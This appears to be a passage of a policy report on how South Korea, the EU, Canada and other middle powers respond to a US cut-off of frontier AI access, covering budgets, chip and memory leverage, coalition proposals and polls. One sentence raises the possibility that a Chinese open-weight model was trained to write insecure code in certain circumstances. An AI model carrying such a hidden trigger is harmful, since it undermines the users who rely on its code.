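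Test scores are more informative. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) lists the four teams' August scores on the Artificial Analysis index: 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. These scores can't be compared with the 26 points Mistral's Large 4 scored in October. Downing called the preview of Large 4 the best model from outside those two countries when it had only 25 points, so Artificial Analysis had presumably moved to harder tests by then.

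### A second, larger programme

By the autumn the government had concluded that its first project was too small. Bae told the National Assembly that Claude Mythos had shown how fast the leaders were moving. The ministry therefore planned a separate frontier programme, and the assembly approved the budget on 2 December. 김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* that the budget includes 4.6 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) for developing a top-level Korean model.

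| | Foundation model project | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2025 | March 2027 |
| Current aim | Models that industry and public bodies will choose to use | A model close to the best Chinese ones |
| Nvidia chips | About 1,000 for each team | 10,000 or more |
| Public money | About 530 billion won | About 4.6 trillion won |
| Form of support | Grants and loaned chips | Investment in return for shares, with private money alongside |

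The September budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is 385 million won, or nearly $290,000, per chip, so the sum presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. Noetra's planned data centre would have almost three times as many chips of the same generation.

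Private investors could make the programme much larger. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reports that an opposition lawmaker put the plan at 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private money. The total, about $12 billion, would be roughly two thirds of the contribution MacAskill's project would require from an average ally. But the lawmaker worried that the government would press companies to contribute. The government had also not yet chosen a developer.

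In 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, an interview transcript, Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but he thought the money could produce something close to China's best open models. He had not decided whether to allow foreign investors.

Some Korean experts doubt that the country needs both programmes. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University as saying that companies and public bodies would simply use the frontier model if it succeeded. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define the frontier, since it will be different next year.

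### Dependence on Washington

Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. Korean start-ups such as FuriosaAI also design AI chips, but the frontier budget is for Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department could therefore slow the programme by delaying export licences, as it could with Noetra.

American companies also own some of the country's new AI infrastructure. Amazon is building a large data centre in Ulsan with the Korean conglomerate SK and promised in October 2025 to invest another $5 billion in Korea by 2031.

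More money is flowing the other way. Under the trade deal the two governments completed in November 2025, Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports. Of this, $150 billion is for shipbuilding and $200 billion is cash for projects the American president selects. The total is nearly a fifth of Korea's annual output, while Japan's $550 billion pledge is about an eighth of Japan's.

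Korea bargained for longer than Japan and secured a limit of $20 billion a year on its cash payments, because officials in Seoul feared that a faster outflow would cause a run on the won. The yearly limit is still almost six times the public money for the frontier programme. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff to 25 per cent because the National Assembly had not yet passed the law needed to carry out the deal. The Assembly passed it in March.

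In its trade talks with Washington, South Korea is negotiating with the ally that helps defend it against nuclear-armed North Korea. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and an American general would command the two countries' combined forces in a war. Seoul also relies on American intelligence. *Segye Ilbo*'s *국정원 “韓·美 오해 해소” 해명에도* (2026) covered reports in October that Washington had restricted some intelligence on North Korean nuclear sites and had kept South Korea's spy agency out of a cybersecurity group with Japan. The agency said the two sides had cleared up a misunderstanding, but the South Korean military said some of the restrictions continued. This dependence would make Seoul cautious about starting a dispute with Washington over AI models.

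### Could Korea withhold its memory chips?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made about four fifths of the world's supply in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. If Korea stopped exporting HBM, Nvidia could not replace it quickly, because Micron has little spare capacity and a new factory takes years to build. Among European allies, only the Netherlands has an equally strong position, through ASML.

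Withholding high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the United States would hurt Korea badly. Semiconductors were about a quarter of the country's exports in 2025, and SK Hynix earns most of its revenue from American customers. Korean factories also need American equipment, software and servicing. Since December 2024, Washington has used that dependence to restrict sales of Korean HBM to China. If Korea cut off memory supplies in a dispute, the United States could stop providing spare parts for the factories.

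Korea would also damage its own AI programmes by withholding high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Vera Rubin chips it wants for the frontier model need HBM, most of which Korean companies make. If Nvidia couldn't build the chips, Korean developers would be waiting for them alongside American ones.

Korea has faced a similar threat itself. In July 2019 Japan tightened exports of three chip-making chemicals to Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean factories kept running, and their owners found new suppliers, some of them in Korea. Japanese makers of one of the chemicals, hydrogen fluoride, lost much of their Korean business. Replacing Korean HBM would be far harder, but if Korea cut off supply, Washington would have a strong reason to pay Micron to expand.

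After the June order, Lim Jong-in of Korea University suggested a gentler use of the same strength. He argued in Nam (2026), *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, that Korea should use chip manufacturing to become a trusted partner and secure continued access to AI. Seoul could, for example, promise an American AGI project a steady supply of HBM in exchange for guaranteed access, but it would have to do so before the project had filled its data centres. SK Hynix is also building a packaging plant in Indiana, which will move part of the work to the United States.

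### How Seoul reacted to the June cut-off

South Korea had just gained access to Mythos when the Commerce Department issued its order. Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency joined Project Glasswing on 2 June. Yonhap's *미토스 수출통제에 한국 '글래스윙' 참여 제동* (2026) reported that they lost access about ten days later, before they had really begun to use the model. Like the Japanese banks, they may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

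The immediate harm was small. 이데일리's *'미토스 차단'에 비상 걸린 판교..."한국 독자 AI는 생존 문제* (2026) found no interruption to Korean services, though people in the industry called a Korean AI a matter of survival. Korean officials reacted more quietly than those in Paris or Brussels. The science ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing a response with the presidential security office. There is no public sign that Seoul asked Washington for an exemption, though it may have done so in private.

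Ha Jung-woo, until recently the president's senior adviser on AI, wrote that such things could happen at any time. He wanted Korea to keep cooperating with other countries while having its own capability for emergencies. Five weeks after the order, Bae announced plans for a Korean model to find security flaws in public systems. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links that push to fears of losing access to foreign models.

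The order probably had less to do with the frontier programme. According to the lawmaker who questioned Bae in October, the ministry had sent its draft budget to the finance authorities on 29 May, two weeks before the cut-off. The government has not published the draft, so it is unclear whether it already included the programme. Bae attributed the programme to the arrival of Mythos in April and the speed of the competition.

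### Platforms, maps and the AI law

American officials and companies have complained for years about Korean digital rules. In the joint fact sheet on the trade deal, Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on online platforms and network usage fees, and to make it easier to send data abroad, including location data.

| Subject | American complaint | What Seoul did |
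|---|---|---|
| Online platforms | Proposed competition rules would fall mainly on companies such as Google and Apple | Held back the strictest bill during the trade talks |
| Map data | Google could not export detailed maps of the country | Refused in 2007 and 2016, then agreed in February 2026 with security conditions |
| Government cloud services | Security rules shut out American providers | Opened the least sensitive work to Microsoft, Google and Amazon by 2025 |
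| AI Basic Act | Foreign developers face extra duties, such as appointing a local representative | Kept the law, which took effect in January 2026, but promised at least a year without fines |

Seoul made its largest concession on maps. Korean governments had long argued that detailed maps on foreign servers could help North Korea choose targets, and Google now has to obscure military sites. Seoul also delayed a bill on platforms but kept its existing competition powers. These concessions did not end the dispute. In January 2026 two American investors in Coupang, an online retailer with its headquarters in the United States and most of its business in Korea, asked Washington to investigate how Korea had treated the company after a huge data leak.

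The grace period in the AI Basic Act is harder to read as a concession to the United States, because the law's largest fine is only 30 million won (about $22,000) and Korean companies had also asked for lenient enforcement. Like the EU's delay to its AI rules, it would probably have come without American pressure. None of these concessions won Korea an exemption in June.

### A reserve with larger ambitions

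While Japan has publicly told Washington what kind of access it wants, Korean ministers talk more about what Korea will build. Bae calls frontier AI a "national strategic asset" and expects the gap between countries with and without it to widen. Ryu's target does not sound like an attempt to replace American models, though Bae's remarks do. If the programme succeeds, Korea will have a model about as good as China's best open ones, and Korean companies that need something better will keep buying American models.

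Chinese models are therefore the most likely to lose Korean customers. A Korean model would be worth having even though Korea can already download Chinese open-weight models for free and run them in an emergency. Ministries and the armed forces would trust a Korean model more, the country would have engineers who could keep improving it, and Chinese developers might stop publishing their weights.

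Korea also plans to keep its reserve in everyday use. The September budget proposal included 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a free service built on Korean models that could handle about 10 million users a day. In a crisis, a hospital or ministry whose staff already use a Korean model could switch to it more easily than one that had left it unused.

As with Mistral's models in Europe, such a fallback should make Seoul more willing to accept a junior role in an American project. MacAskill's limit on unauthorised training would also constrain Korea less than Japan, at least at first. If the new chips perform as well as those in Noetra's planned data centre, 10,000 of them would take nearly nine months to pass the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A training run of two or three months would stay well below it, unless private investors paid for several times as many chips.

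## Proposals for middle powers to pool capacity or bargain together

Britain, Japan and South Korea have mostly dealt with Washington one at a time. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers negotiating alone with a much stronger state do so from weakness and end up competing to be the most accommodating. According to IEP Bocconi's *A Seat at the Table* (2026), his premise was that the rules-based order under American leadership had become a fiction. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers.

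Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries built middle-power coalitions on single issues in the 1990s. CSDS (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, describes those countries as invariably supportive of the United States, whereas a coalition on AI might have to hold together against American pressure. Its members would also have economies of very different sizes. The economist Weder di Mauro (2026) finds it "puzzling" that people call Europe a middle power, since its economy is ten times larger than Canada's.

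### What governments have paid for

Canada and the EU announced a "Strategic Partnership of the Future" in June 2025, and in December their ministers signed a memorandum on AI in Montreal. Canada and Germany followed with a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. These agreements are statements of intent, while the joint projects with committed funding are older or smaller, or serve other purposes.

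| Arrangement | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| EU-Canada memorandum on AI | None | Talks on adoption, computing and research |
| SAFE, an EU loan scheme that Canada agreed to join in December 2025 | €150 billion in loans | Joint arms purchases |
| Horizon Europe, open in part to Canadian researchers since 2024 | Shared research budget, with a Canadian contribution | Research grants in many fields |
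| JUPITER supercomputer in Germany | About €500 million, half from the EU | Public research computing |
| OpenEuroLLM | About €37 million | Open models for European languages |

Canada's firmest commitment to Europe therefore concerns weapons. Britain tried to join the same loan scheme, but its talks with the EU collapsed in November 2025 because the two sides could not agree on an entry fee. On AI, Canada has spent mainly at home, starting with a 2024 plan to invest up to C$2 billion in domestic compute. No group of middle powers has yet funded a joint frontier model.

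### Sharing some layers and buying others

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres, testing and some datasets. Each country would keep control of the applications built on top and continue to buy American chips and services. The aim is to have enough alternatives that losing one supplier would not force a government to give in.

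The plan concentrates on AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less established. China is very strong there, with 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings therefore suggests avoiding competition on price and targeting hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and acknowledges that the most plausible European and national schemes could supply only tens of billions. A joint European bond might raise more, but the EU budget needs unanimity, and any new borrowing would probably be challenged in court. Money that governments already spend is a more promising source. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1 per cent of that to the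 coalition's products, suppliers could borrow against €20 billion of orders a year, twice the maximum public funding for the whole gigafactory tender. Japanese and Korean companies could bid for European contracts, and European companies for theirs. World trade rules limit such preferences but allow exceptions for security.

Brookings bases its rules for the coalition on the success of Airbus and the failure of Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus was a company with a balance sheet and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for delivering. The coalition would give members access in proportion to their contributions and decide large allocations by supermajority, so that no single country could block them. It could start with a few governments and companies paying for a joint project around Japan's Noetra.

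That start would test whether members want to share. Noetra's investors already hesitate to give one another their best data, even though they are all in the same country. Washington might also respond with licence conditions on chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs or pressure through defence ties. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips and keeping software portable. That would help keep an existing data centre running during a dispute, but it would not supply the chips to build another.

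### Would integration give allies leverage or take it away?

Anton Leicht proposes that allies import frontier AI and make themselves hard to cut off. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is to put frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. To secure the supply, Leicht wants "compute for access" deals, in which an ally would offer land, power and quick permits for data centres, and the American developer would promise to sell the same models in the ally's country as in the United States.

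Leicht distinguishes three risks for an importer and gives each its own remedy:

- The supplier raises prices or withholds its best version. The remedy is software that can switch between suppliers.
- The supplier runs short of compute and serves someone else. The remedy is to spread purchases over data centres in several countries.
- The supplier, or its government, cuts the ally off. No contract removes this risk, but secure national data centres and a second-rank model from a close ally would limit the damage.

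Leicht would rather allied governments sign deals with American companies than with Washington. Treaties get caught up in other disputes, as Britain's technology deal did, while a company with billions invested in allied data centres has a reason to lobby against a cut-off. *Forging a Pax Silica* describes the goal as an alliance based on mutual technological leverage. His later essay "Alliance Engine" extends the bargain to factories, where American companies would supply the models and Europe would supply the industrial data and expertise.

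Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads the EuroStack campaign for European technology, thinks this would end what remains of Europe's independence. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) quotes Leicht's claim that allies with manufacturing capacity can gain "leverage over America's AI industry in return", and asks who would control the system once model and factory were joined. In a second version, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues that the profits from a joint venture go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on each side's outside options. A factory that has rebuilt its processes around one model, and let it read its designs, prices and correspondence, no longer has a good outside option. She doubts that any contract would hold for long after that, and compares the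 bargain to the one between two app stores and two million apps.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a toolmaker gains €10 million a year from an American model and would have to spend €15 million to switch suppliers. Before signing, it can play suppliers against each other. Once it has signed, its supplier can raise prices up to the point where switching becomes worthwhile, and the toolmaker will pay. The developer has thousands of customers and would lose little if this one left. According to Caffarra, Leicht replies that each side would depend on the other's exclusive contribution, so neither could exploit the other. That might be true of a whole national industry bargaining as one, but it is hard to believe of individual firms.

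Caffarra's claim that open-weight models have greatly narrowed the gap with the American frontier is in tension with the rest of her case. If the gap is narrow, a factory has an alternative, and the hold-up problem shrinks. If it is still wide, Leicht is right that Europe badly needs American models. Caffarra's best answer is that the lock-in comes more from the cloud than from the model. EuroStack made this point in a July 2026 statement, saying that American companies sell their top models bundled with their own clouds. A buyer could then protect itself by insisting on portable data and separate contracts for the model and the cloud, while still using the American model.

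Neither side explains how Europe would keep access to American frontier models if the US government ordered a company to cut it off. EuroStack doubts that a company's promise of access would survive an instruction from the White House, and Anthropic's compliance with a government order within hours in June supports that doubt. But EuroStack also concedes that Europe will not build a rival to these models, so it offers no other way to get a frontier model. Caffarra complains about opaque funding behind her opponents' proposals, though European technology companies would gain from hers.

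Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, combines the two positions by proposing that the EU make American companies more dependent on Europe while reducing its own dependence on them. The two aims compete for the same sites and electricity, but a government could reserve part of each new data centre for its own use.

### When alignment is a reasonable choice

A paper by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes four paths for a middle power: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share with others, or hedge between suppliers. It says alignment "can be the most rational option" for a state that faces an acute security threat, has little technical capacity or already has strong ties to the superpower. By aligning, such a state gets the best technology quickly and does not have to build or coordinate anything.

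The Chatham House paper's main example of an aligned state is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the Stargate data centre venture, which gave up full independence in exchange for American models and infrastructure. The Emirates could bargain because they had capital and energy that American companies wanted, but this did not exempt them from the June order. Chatham House recommends that an aligned state get its terms in writing, including guaranteed access and the conditions for suspending it, and keep enough expertise at home to be able to leave. A Polish or South Korean government adviser could accept all of these recommendations. The paper classes Japan as a hedger on the grounds that it faces no immediate existential threat, which is surprising given Japan's quarrel with China and its reliance on American troops.

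### The price of an allied frontier model

Leicht's last resort is a frontier model that the allies build themselves. He reasons that if frontier AI determines who is rich and safe, and Washington can't be relied on to share it, only owning a frontier system will be enough. In *The Moonshot*, written days after the June order, he estimated the cost at about $500 billion over four years, though he claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

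| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to voters, regions and industries that might turn against the project | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers such as Mistral | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid connections | $13 billion |
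| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The largest item, at a little under $100,000 per installed chip, is the least certain. The EU's target for its gigafactories implies about €50,000 per chip, while South Korea has budgeted nearly $290,000 for each chip of a newer generation. At the Korean price, the chips alone would cost about $870 billion. Leicht has estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion, which would put the total near $600 billion by now.

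Governments have committed far less than this. The maximum public funding for the gigafactories, Japan's support for Noetra, South Korea's frontier programme and Canada's compute plan add up to roughly $23 billion, less than 5 per cent of Leicht's original figure, and each government plans to spend its share at home. Middle powers also start well behind the United States in compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, almost fourteen times that of the other six G7 countries combined.

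Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably stay out to protect their ties with Washington, leaving the EU, Canada and Australia. If those three shared $500 billion in proportion to the size of their economies, the EU would pay around $420 billion, Canada $45 billion and Australia $35 billion. Canada's share would be more than twice what an average ally would pay under MacAskill's proposal for an American-led project. Spread over four years, the total would be about half a per cent of the three economies' combined output each year. They could afford it, and they would own the developer, but their governments would be borrowing for a venture that might fail completely.

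The project would need Washington to tolerate the sale of all 3 million chips. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which wants more customers, would lobby for the sale, and that American officials would not take the project seriously enough to stop it. But officials would take it seriously as soon as it began to succeed.

**Talent.** He would hire seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff, mostly from American developers. They would bring techniques their employers keep secret, though this is getting harder because the companies now share less internally. The new staff would also need AI coding agents. The best of these are American, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its top models for building rival ones.

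Leicht expects a first model within months of the first data centres opening and a frontier model about two years after launch, which is less time than most European public projects take to choose a site.

**Hosting and staying together.** He would spread the data centres over countries with spare electricity, including Australia, Spain, France and Finland, which would give several governments something to show their voters. Members would pay most of their money in advance and lose it if they left. Washington would have a strong incentive to tempt them away one by one. If the project needed six members and each had a 90 per cent chance of staying for four years, independently of the others, the chance of all six staying would be only 53 per cent.

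Leicht concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". This prediction lowers the value of the allies' best alternative to junior partnership. In the formula from the first section, suppose success would be worth 90 to an ally, failure would leave it with 5, and the allies' own project has a one-in-five chance of success. Then *I* is 22 instead of 40, and an ally should join the Americans if it puts the chance of lasting access above 13 per cent, down from 33.

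### A cheaper fallback

The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model licensed for commercial use. Lawfare reports that Z.ai marketed the model by promising borderless access. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could have cut off access to a downloaded copy.

CEPA's *Europe Dominates AI’s Plumbing* calls a technology partnership with China a "catastrophic mistake", citing telecoms, ports and power grids, where Chinese suppliers became entrenched and Beijing used the resulting dependence. The warning applies less well to a downloaded Chinese model running on a European server, which needs no Chinese engineers or updates. But its developers may have trained it to avoid subjects that Beijing dislikes or, in theory, to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and testers cannot reliably rule this out. A tax office could probably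 accept that risk, but an army could not.

Countries that rely on Chinese models are also betting that future ones will be published, and Leicht doubts that Chinese developers would keep publishing once other countries depended on them. A shared allied model a little behind the frontier would avoid that risk, and people who disagree about almost everything else support one. EuroStack does not object to it as insurance, and Leicht himself has suggested making Mistral a joint fallback for European allies. In *The Moonshot*, however, he argues that a second-rank model is useless if the frontier is decisive and inaccessible, and unnecessary if it is not. He does not consider a short, unplanned cut-off, which has already happened. A second-rank model would keep hospitals running during one.

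The project is affordable. Public spending on South Korea's frontier programme, which has much the same aim, will be less than 1 per cent of Leicht's figure. However, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht doubted that the Americans would accept an allied project that published the weights of near-frontier models, since it would undercut their companies after about four months and give terrorists the same abilities.

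### Threats to withhold machines, memory and materials

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" to protect sales of American chips to his project. If Washington stopped the sales, the coalition would restrict the lithography machines, raw materials and memory chips that American AI also needs. He thinks this would work better than earlier talk of using ASML as leverage, because the coalition would ask only that Washington let Nvidia keep selling. Nvidia, which would suffer first, would argue the allies' case.

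China has shown that such a threat can get Washington to suspend an export control. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. That November, Washington suspended a new rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended its latest restrictions in return. But unlike China, every country that could lead the allied version of this threat, except perhaps France, relies on American troops for its defence.

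The shield is also weaker than it looks. It includes memory chips only if South Korea joins, which Leicht considers unlikely. ASML's newest machines go mostly to factories in Asia, especially those in Taiwan where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Stopping deliveries would have little effect at first, though it would slow the growth of chip supply over several years. Ending service on installed machines would reduce production much sooner, but it would also reduce the supply of the chips that the coalition was trying to buy. Washington could also retaliate against ASML, because American rules already cover some foreign chip-making equipment that contains American technology.

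A forum post, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, goes further and argues that allies refused access to frontier AI should stop sending chips to the United States and be willing to side with China. For Japan or Taiwan, this would mean seeking help from the country they most fear, and American negotiators would know it. Brookings argues that allies should not use their position to apply pressure at all, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It proposes instead making the mutual dependence visible so that it restrains both sides. Visibility alone achieved little in June, when Washington hardly considered its allies.

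The same assets may be more useful against China. IEP Bocconi's *Why Europe Risks Losing its Strategic Moment* cites a study finding that the EU and Japan could gain significant bargaining power over China by pooling their strengths. Neither depends on China for protection, and Washington would probably approve.

### Forming the coalition first

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj replies to Leicht and worries that Leicht's honesty about the price becomes a case for doing nothing. The reply proposes that allies form a coalition now, pool their supply-chain strengths and bargain for access to American models, without first committing $500 billion. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* gives the general reason for bargaining together, which is that Washington has more leverage over countries one at a time than over a cohesive bloc. In *What Europe 2031 Gets Wrong*, von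 Thun also wants a coalition but thinks it should build its members' own capabilities as well as secure access.

The record so far gives mixed support to bargaining together. At Evian, several G7 governments jointly raised an exemption for trusted partners and got nothing. Japan, negotiating mostly alone, got Mythos in about three weeks, and Britain regained its early testing on its own. But both gains were narrow, and Washington or the company could withdraw them. The governments at Evian also had only a few days to prepare and had not agreed on anything they would withhold, so the summit was a poor test of what an organised bloc could do.

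A coalition could begin by agreeing, at no financial cost, that any access terms one member obtains must be open to all the others. Washington could then no longer win over Britain or Japan with a private exemption, so members would have much less reason to defect. But the United States would have to offer each concession to every member, and it might grant fewer of them. Britain and Japan would have the most to lose by signing because they have done best on their own.

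## Public opinion on the United States and on dependence

Voters in most allied countries have lost trust in the United States since Trump returned to office, and a government that joined an American AGI project would have to defend the decision to them. Polls on the subject are easy to misread because they measure four different things, and someone who dislikes Trump can still value the alliance and use ChatGPT every day. The four are confidence in the American president, trust in the United States as a partner, worry about dependence on its technology, and willingness to pay more or accept worse products to reduce that dependence.

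The Pew Research Center ran the widest recent survey, interviewing 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Pew asked whether they had confidence in Trump "to do the right thing regarding world affairs", and how reliable the United States was as a partner to their country. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Eurobarometer, the EU's polling series, asked about technology in February and March. *Digital Decade* (Europalov, 2026) gives its results for the whole EU, and *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026) gives some national ones. A dash in the table means there is no comparable figure.

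| | Confidence in Trump | US is a reliable partner (2022 in brackets) | Want less dependence on technology from outside the EU | Would switch to an EU provider at a higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25% | 59% (76%) | — | — |
| Poland | 29% | 57% (85%) | — | — |
| South Korea | 22% | 57% (83%) | — | — |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 49% (82%) | — | — |
| Germany | 16% | 39% (83%) | 87% | — |
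| Australia | 18% | 37% (79%) | — | — |
| Canada | 20% | 35% (83%) | — | — |
| Sweden | 11% | 31% (83%) | 88% | 73% |
| France | 15% | 27% (62%) | — | — |
| Denmark | — | — | 87% | 76% |
| Estonia | — | — | — | 35% |
| EU as a whole | — | — | 82% | 58% |

### Reliable, but not attentive

In every country for which the table gives both Pew answers, more people called the United States reliable than had confidence in Trump. The gap is widest in South Korea and Japan, at about 35 points. Those two and Poland are the only countries in the table where a majority still considers the United States reliable. All three have a threatening neighbour, so people there may be judging whether America would help in a war more than whether they like its behaviour.

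Far fewer people thought that Washington considers the interests of countries like theirs when it makes policy: only 27 per cent in Japan and 21 per cent in South Korea. In the Netherlands, 41 per cent called the United States reliable, but only 11 per cent thought it considered Dutch interests. An access guarantee would reassure people who fear that America will abandon them, but it would do little for those who think Washington ignores them, who might care more about votes in the project.

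National polls suggest that Asian trust in the United States is shallower than Pew's figures imply. In early 2025 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found that 77 per cent of Japanese people doubted that the United States would protect Japan in a crisis. The same year, the Asan Institute in Seoul found that 76 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Many South Koreans evidently want both the alliance and a fallback, which is also their government's approach to AI.

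Australia is the clearest example of public distrust of the United States coexisting with attachment to the alliance. In the Lowy Institute's *Trust in the United States* (2026), the share of Australians who trust the United States "somewhat" or "a great deal" to act responsibly in the world fell from 56 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 31 per cent in 2026. According to Country News' *US no longer viewed as Australia's most important ally* (2026), 51 per cent now consider the relationship with China more important than the one with the United States. Yet almost three in four still say the American alliance matters for Australia's security.

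### Before and after Greenland

Trump's threats over Greenland in January 2026 damaged European opinion of the United States. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the country's net favourability in YouGov polls (the share of people with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) fell by 21 to 27 points in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Denmark (The London Economic, 2026). In Denmark, it dropped to −73.

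Some of the distrust was older. Between March and October 2025, Gallup found that only 9 per cent of Swedes approved of American leadership, compared with 68 per cent of Poles. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports that in polls for the European Council on Foreign Relations, the share of Europeans who see the United States as an ally fell from 22 per cent in November 2024 to 16 per cent a year later and 11 per cent in May 2026. The May 2026 poll covered 19,481 people in 15 countries. Half chose the cooler label "necessary partner", and a quarter called the United States a rival or an adversary.

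Few Europeans have turned to China instead. In eupinions' *Europe's call for greater independence* (2026), only 9 per cent of EU citizens named China as the EU's most valuable ally, while 31 per cent named the United States, down from 51 per cent in 2024. The Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) nonetheless reports that more countries have confidence in Xi Jinping than in Trump. Many Europeans would rather have no leader. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europeans call for greater independence* (2026) found that 73 per cent wanted the EU to "go its own way", up from 63 per cent in 2024.

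Pew, Eurobarometer and ECFR had all finished interviewing by the June cut-off, and no comparable survey is known to have repeated its questions since, so the effect on opinion is unknown. The effect may have been small, because many people already expected something like the cut-off. *Most Europeans fear Trump could cut off digital services* (2026) reported in March that 86 per cent of those surveyed thought it likely that the United States could restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59 per cent said the risk was already real.

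Opinion of the United States could also recover. The Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* (2026) shows that people's views of the country now follow their views of its president more closely. In YouGov's *Where do Western Europeans stand on Europe's relationship with the USA*, 57 per cent of Danes and about half of the British, French, Italians and Spaniards expected American policy towards Europe to return to normal after Trump, but only 39 per cent of Germans did. An allied leader might therefore find it easier to join an American AGI project under the next president, although membership would also have to last through the following presidency.

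### Who would pay to depend less?

Europeans distrust American technology companies almost as much as they distrust Trump. In six large EU countries, 84 per cent of respondents did not trust these companies to handle their personal data responsibly, and 93 per cent did not trust Chinese ones (O'Regan 2026, *8 in 10 Europeans don't trust US, Chinese firms with data*). In a March YouGov survey of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland, about 60 per cent thought it a good idea to replace American services such as email, data storage and video calls, and 13 per cent thought it a bad one (Scott 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). But respondents were evenly divided on whether this was realistic, and Germans were the most doubtful, with 51 per cent calling it unrealistic.

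Whether people would pay for the change depends heavily on how a pollster asks. When Eurobarometer explicitly mentioned a higher cost, 58 per cent of EU citizens still said they would switch. About a month later, YouGov asked 5,355 people in the same five countries as in March to name up to two things that mattered most when they chose a provider (*European Political Monthly Survey Results*, 2026). Depending on the country, 40 to 45 per cent chose price and only 4 to 14 per cent chose the location of the provider's headquarters. Majorities also wanted to be free to choose a provider from anywhere.

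The software industry group BSA (2026) commissioned the April survey and used it to argue against European restrictions. Two features of the questions favoured its case. The headquarters option was "in the EU or an allied country", which could include the United States, so people who wanted to avoid American companies had no clear way to say so. The question about free choice asked people to assume that every provider followed EU rules, which removed one of the main reasons for concern.

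But Eurobarometer's question also makes it easy to say yes, because it does not specify the extra cost. Half of respondents said better security and reliability would encourage them to switch, and only a third mentioned reducing dependence on countries outside the EU. Answers can also vary between surveys. In Poland, the Digital Poland Foundation's *Seven out of ten Poles are willing to pay extra* (2026) found 71 per cent willing to pay more for domestic or European technology, but in YouGov's March survey only about half of Poles even thought replacing American services was a good idea.

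Governments have done little to test the public's willingness to pay for European services. Danes are the most willing in the EU, and Trindade Pereira reports that their government has set aside 80 million kroner for 2026 to 2029 to reduce dependence on large technology companies. That is about 13 kroner, or less than €2, per Dane over the four years.

### What people actually use

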